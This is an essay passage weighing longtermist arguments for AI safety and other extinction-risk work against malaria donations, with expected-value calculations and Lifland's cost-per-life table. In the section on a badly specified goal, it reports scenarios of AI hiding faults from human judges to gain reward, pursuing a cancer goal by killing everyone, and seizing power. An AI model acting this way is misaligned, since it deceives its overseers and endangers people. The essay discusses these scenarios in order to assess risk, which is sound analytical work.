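Suppose that Ord's one-in-six risk applied to every century. If we survived this century, we would on average have about six more, counting the one in which disaster struck. Eighty trillion people over 700,000 years is about 11 billion a century, so surviving would lead to about 70 billion further lives instead of eighty trillion. The break-even reduction for a dollar would rise more than a thousandfold, to about three in a million billion. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, the dollar would still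 do more good than one spent on malaria, but only about three times as much instead of 4,000 times.

One response is that the risk may be lower. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks that Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1 percent a year is at least ten times too high. At a constant 0.01 percent a year, we could expect to last about 10,000 years, which means just over a trillion people. That is far more than 70 billion, but only about a seventieth of MacAskill's number. Anyone who accepts this lower risk must also accept that the danger this century is much smaller than Ord believes.

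The more common response is that we live in a "time of perils," in which risk is high now but will fall to almost nothing if we survive the next few centuries. Future Matters, a newsletter about longtermism, reported in 2022 that most prominent thinkers on existential risk held this view. MacAskill sees some reason for optimism because people don't want to die in a catastrophe and so tend to develop defenses. Thorstad thinks the evidence is weak for the versions that support the largest estimates, which require risk to fall by four or five orders of magnitude and then stay low without interruption for a million years or more.

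Yetter Chappell replied that the time of perils needn't be likely. A 1 percent chance of eighty trillion lives gives an expected 800 billion, more than ten times the 70 billion we could expect if risk stayed high. He is right, so it isn't enough for Thorstad to show that the evidence for falling risk is inconclusive.

Thorstad replies that the 1 percent needs support too. He uses the term "nontrivial probability gambit" for assigning a claim a modest probability without new evidence and relying on the size of the stakes to make the case. He invents a "time of carols," in which everyone in the future is tied up and has to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. We can make up countless detailed stories about the far future, most of which rule each other out, so nearly all of them must be extremely improbable. Yetter Chappell responded that the 1 percent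 was only an illustration, and that falling risk is far more credible than the carols. It is more credible, since societies have often learned to control dangers. But they have never kept one under control for thousands of centuries, so it's hard to say whether 1 percent is too generous.

Thorstad also argues that longtermists can't keep making this move. For eighty trillion lives, Greaves and MacAskill's estimate implies a 4,000-fold advantage over the malaria charity. If the time of perils has a 1 percent chance of being real, that advantage falls to about 40-fold. If we are only 10 percent confident that creating a happy life is as good as saving one, it falls to about fourfold. If Greaves and MacAskill were also ten times too optimistic about what a billion dollars can achieve, the malaria charity does more good. None of these discounts is extreme, though a longtermist could reasonably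 dispute each one.

Or the longtermist could replace eighty trillion with 10⁵², as the blogger Bentham's Bulldog does in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. If Bostrom's figure has a 0.01 percent chance of being right, lowering extinction risk by one part in 10²⁰ saves 10²⁸ lives on average. The blogger adds that if there is any chance of creating infinitely many happy minds, the expected number is infinite. No ordinary doubt about the research could then make the malaria charity the better choice. Chivers found the mugger's offer silly for the same reason, since the mugger can always name a reward that makes paying rational, however little you trust him.

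## Whether concern about AI depends on longtermism

The argument over eighty trillion future lives matters less if AI might soon kill the eight billion people already alive. Many people who work on AI safety think it might, and some of them say their concern has little to do with longtermism. If they are right, a reader could reject most of MacAskill's argument and still share their concern about AI.

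### AI in "What We Owe the Future"

MacAskill treats AI mainly as something that could settle the world's values for a very long time. Alexander describes several ways this might happen. If only dictators had AI, they might build surveillance states that nobody could overthrow, while AI that everyone shared might make dictatorship impossible. AI systems might also rule us themselves, kindly or not, depending on how well we designed them. The worst version of this is takeover by misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend.

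The book treats pandemics and war separately from AI, as threats of extinction. MacAskill doubts that either would kill everyone, since New Zealand might escape the worst of a nuclear winter and an isolated country might survive a pandemic. He doesn't quite count an AI takeover as extinction, because the AI would still exist. That distinction makes sense if the question is who or what will govern the far future, but a takeover would be just as bad for the people it killed either way.

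The journalist Kelsey Piper, who agrees with nearly all of the longtermist worldview, complained in the magazine Asterisk that MacAskill's priorities are eccentric even within his own movement. In a footnote, MacAskill puts the chance that we lose control of the future to AI this century at around 3 percent. Piper writes that most longtermists are much more pessimistic. Future Matters reported in 2022 that Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave a 25 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from a misaligned AI takeover by 2100.

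MacAskill thinks we will more likely learn to give AI systems the goals we want and then give them the narrow values of our own century. Piper thinks we will more likely fail to set their goals at all. Improving our values before AI arrives could be enormously important if MacAskill is right, but it will achieve little for the far future if Piper is right, because the machines won't have our values, good or bad. She would rather work on things that make extinction less likely, such as better protective equipment and monitoring wastewater for new diseases.

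Piper is right that much of the book's advice depends on a technical forecast that MacAskill barely defends. But his 3 percent isn't reassuring, because a 3 percent chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 240 million expected deaths.

### A badly specified goal

Chivers explains the danger much as Piper does. The title of *The AI Does Not Hate You* comes from Yudkowsky's remark that an AI could have no feelings about you and still have another use for your atoms. When Leslie asked why a machine would want to destroy us, Chivers described experiments in which researchers evolved programs by breeding from the most successful ones. In one task, they wanted a simulated creature to travel from one point to another, and expected it to grow legs. The winner was a very tall tower with weights on top, which fell over toward the target. In another, the programs played tic-tac-toe on a huge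 board. One made moves trillions of squares away, and its opponents crashed because they couldn't hold such a large board in memory.

Chivers then imagined asking a very powerful AI to rid the world of cancer. If its goal is to reduce the number of cancer cells to zero, it might find it easier to hack into nuclear missile silos and kill everyone, which would also destroy the cancer cells, than to cure the disease. A clever AI might know that we didn't want this, but it would have no reason to care. Chivers compared this to the way evolution shaped us to reproduce by giving us a liking for sex and sweet food. We know what those pleasures are for, but we pursue them without trying to have as many descendants as possible.

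These examples illustrate two different problems. In the cancer story, somebody set the wrong goal, and a better instruction might have prevented the disaster. In the evolution story, training produced a different goal from the one it rewarded, so a better instruction might not help. Today's AI systems are more like the evolution story, because companies train them and do not write their goals line by line.

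Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, described to Future Matters how this could go wrong. A company trains a system to predict what happens on a computer screen, then to imitate people at work, and finally to earn rewards from human judges. Because the judges can reward only what they see, a system that hides a fault in a product may earn more reward than one that reports it. Cotra didn't think this was necessarily very dangerous by itself. Her takeover scenario also assumed that the method would produce systems able to do all the work of human scientists, that the company was racing its rivals, and that it didn't take deliberate deception seriously. Her assumptions and Chivers's examples explain how a disaster could happen but don't give its probability.

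### The case without future people

Alexander thinks longtermists make their case about AI needlessly difficult. They ask people to care about descendants in the year 30,000 as much as about themselves, when they could say that AI "might kill you and everyone you know." He relied on an earlier forecast by Cotra, which gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50 percent by 2052. He makes the same point about pandemics and nuclear weapons, since most of the projects longtermists fund are meant to prevent disasters in the next 10 to 30 years.

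Matthew Yglesias (2022), in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, asks us to imagine that people working on bed nets discover a new malaria parasite that is likely to wipe out humanity within our lifetimes. They would have to persuade others that the parasite was real, but not convert them to the philosophy that had led them to work on bed nets. Yglesias thinks AI is similar. The claim that AI may well cause human extinction in the next 20 to 40 years is very controversial, but if it is true, hardly anyone needs an argument for trying to stop it.

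Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, takes a similar view in *Debating myself*. He thinks the risk from AI is so large and neglected that it would deserve attention even on modest estimates of how many people it might affect. He is less sure about working on very small risks, and has mixed feelings about whether creating a good life is as valuable as preventing an early death.

So we can have good reason to worry about AI without being longtermists, but it doesn't follow that AI safety is the best use of a donor's money.

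### What a billion dollars must achieve for people now alive

At $5,000 a life, a billion dollars given to a malaria charity saves 200,000 people. If only the eight billion people now alive count, a billion dollars spent on AI safety has to lower the risk of extinction by

200,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 40,000

to do as much good. This is 10,000 times the reduction needed when eighty trillion future people count too. On Greaves and MacAskill's minimum estimate of one in 100,000, the money would save 80,000 people now alive on average, well under half of what the charity would save. AI safety then wins only if future people count, though it would win anyway if the true chance were three times higher.

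In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) makes a similar calculation. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, he writes, they would save more than eight million lives on average. (This is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points.) A malaria charity would need about $40 billion to save that many. Gowers has joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although he isn't sure how worried he ought to be. The calculation shows why the work would be worth doing if it succeeded, but it doesn't estimate how likely mathematicians are to achieve a reduction of that size.

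In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Eli Lifland (2022) tested whether concern for people alive today is enough to justify prioritizing existential risks. For AI, he used an 80,000 Hours estimate that another $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1 percent. He assumed 30 years of spending and, following Ord, a total risk of 10 percent. On these assumptions, $3 billion would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point and save eight million people, at $375 each. He made similar estimates for other causes.

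| Cause | Lifland's cost per life saved, counting only current lives |
|---|---|
| Preventing an AI catastrophe | $375 |
| Animal welfare (equivalent in human lives) | $450 |
| Preventing an extinction-level pandemic | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health, such as bed nets | $4,500 |

AI comes first in this table, as Alexander pointed out in reply. But Lifland considers the estimates so rough that he treats causes within a factor of ten to a hundred of each other as about equal, and every cause in the table falls within that range. He concludes that a donor who ranks AI clearly first probably has to care about future people or hold a debatable belief about how easily we can reduce the risk.

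The table's ranking is also fragile because Lifland is more optimistic about spending on pandemics than on nuclear war. His pandemic figure starts from a published estimate that implies a cost of $104,000 a life, and he then assumes that money goes about a hundred times further. For nuclear war, he assumes that it goes only ten times further than in the same estimate. If he had been as optimistic about nuclear war, preventing it would have cost about $125 a life and ranked ahead of AI. If only people alive today count, a war that kills five billion of them is more than half as bad as extinction.

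Benjamin Todd, another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in the comments on Lifland's post that the first billion dollars spent on reducing existential risk may do a great deal of good, but that donors and governments will probably spend tens of billions in the coming decades. He guessed that the returns would by then be 10 to 100 times lower. That would raise Lifland's cost estimate for AI to between $3,750 and $37,500 per life saved, so a donor who cares only about people alive today might do better to buy bed nets.

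Todd thinks existential risk becomes the top priority if future generations matter at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one. A stable population of eight billion would produce ten times that many people, 80 billion, in a little over 700 years. Even if Ord's one-in-six risk recurred every century, we could expect about 70 billion more people after this century. A donor who cares about the next few centuries can therefore get close to ranking AI first without relying on estimates of eighty trillion future lives, let alone 10⁵².

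Alexander also appeals to more than the interests of people now alive. He told Lifland that his own longtermism, such as it is, rests on the idea that human extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. Lifland replied that if this is a large part of the reason for working on these risks, people should say so when they try to recruit others. That seems right, though the feeling that extinction would be extra bad is common, and people can have it without accepting the total view.

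The threat to "you and everyone you know" is also a weaker reason to donate than it seems. At the break-even rate, a $500 donation lowers your own chance of dying in a catastrophe by one in 80 billion, and that alone isn't worth $500. The donation is worthwhile only because it does the same for eight billion other people, nearly all of them strangers. The argument therefore works without counting future people, but only for someone who cares about strangers as much as the malaria donor does.

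A government could justify spending far more on AI safety just to protect its own citizens. Todd calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth $16.5 trillion to the United States in an ordinary government cost-benefit analysis, or about $5 million for each of 3.3 million lives. Lifland answers that effective altruists should compare AI safety work with the best opportunities anywhere in the world, which is a much harder test.

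Yglesias thinks that the search for a single top priority is "a little bit fake." He gives 10 percent of his newsletter's subscription revenue to a GiveWell fund and writes about AI only occasionally, because writing about it every week would bore his readers and help nobody. He also hadn't seen anyone in these debates claim to have a plan that would probably prevent extinction and needed only another $75 million. This is a good answer for a journalist, and it would suit Chivers, who also takes AI seriously and gives to malaria charities, but a foundation with billions to spend still has to choose between AI and malaria.

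### Shorter timelines

MacAskill's views have since moved much closer to those of the people Piper said he disagreed with. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. When he attended seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013, he thought they were unlikely to have much effect. He had also doubted that we live at an especially important time, partly because technological progress had been steady for a century. But people who reasoned from the details of particular technologies kept making better predictions than people who extrapolated from long-run averages, first about the coronavirus and then about AI. He now works at Forethought, a research nonprofit, on how to prepare for a century's worth of technological change happening in a decade. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with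 outstanding records in forecasting contests, mostly didn't share his expectations.

By 2026 MacAskill was working on the character of AI systems, as he told 80,000 Hours in a later interview. He expects these systems to advise heads of state, run military projects and eventually do most of the world's work, while a few people at a few companies decide how they will behave. He thinks this research matters most if those companies succeed in giving AI the character they choose, so his emphasis still differs from Piper's. But he is also looking for ways to make misaligned AI less dangerous, such as making AI systems risk-averse, so that one with the wrong goals would prefer a guaranteed deal with humans to a gamble on seizing power.

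Other people also shortened their AI timelines around the time MacAskill's book came out, though to later dates than he now gives. Yglesias reported in 2022 that Cotra had brought her median date for transformative AI forward from about 2050 to 2040. Chivers told Leslie in 2023 that a survey a few years earlier had given even odds of general AI by 2065, but that after ChatGPT came out, researchers were talking about 20 or 30 years.

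These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) estimated something different, the chance that smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death, which he put at about 50 percent. Someone could expect superhuman AI next year and still think it will almost certainly be safe. According to Future Matters, Samotsvety estimated the two separately, giving a 32 percent chance of general AI within 20 years and a 38 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if general AI arrived by 2070. Suppose there is an even chance of superhuman AI within five years. If it would then have a 1 in 36 chance of killing us, the lowest odds Chivers attributed to people he took seriously, AI arriving in that time adds a risk of about 1.4 percent. If it would have a 1 in 2 chance of killing us,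 the added risk is 25 percent.

An earlier date doesn't necessarily make a catastrophe more likely, except by leaving us less time to prepare, but it does affect the calculation for people now alive. One commenter on Lifland's post observed that if a catastrophe is many decades away, many people alive today will have died of something else first, and the rest will have fewer years to lose. Nearly all of them will still be alive if it comes within five years. However, Lifland's estimate for AI assumed 30 years of spending, and a donor who expects superhuman AI within five years can't count on more than five years of it.

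Chivers does not appear to have commented on MacAskill's or Irving's estimates, or to have withdrawn his comparison with Pascal's mugging. His last long discussion of the subject seems to be The Studies Show episode *The AI apocalypse debate* (2023). The show notes recommend his book, as well as a post in which the journalist Timothy B. Lee explains why he isn't worried and a Nature editorial that called AI doomsday a distraction.

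If the case for AI safety rests on people alive today, however, the comparison is no longer a reason to dismiss the danger, because nobody can increase their number to make up for a smaller chance. Chivers could still doubt that a particular donation would help, because we can't test whether a billion dollars of research lowers the risk by one in 4,000 or one in 400,000. The malaria charity does more good if the second figure is right.
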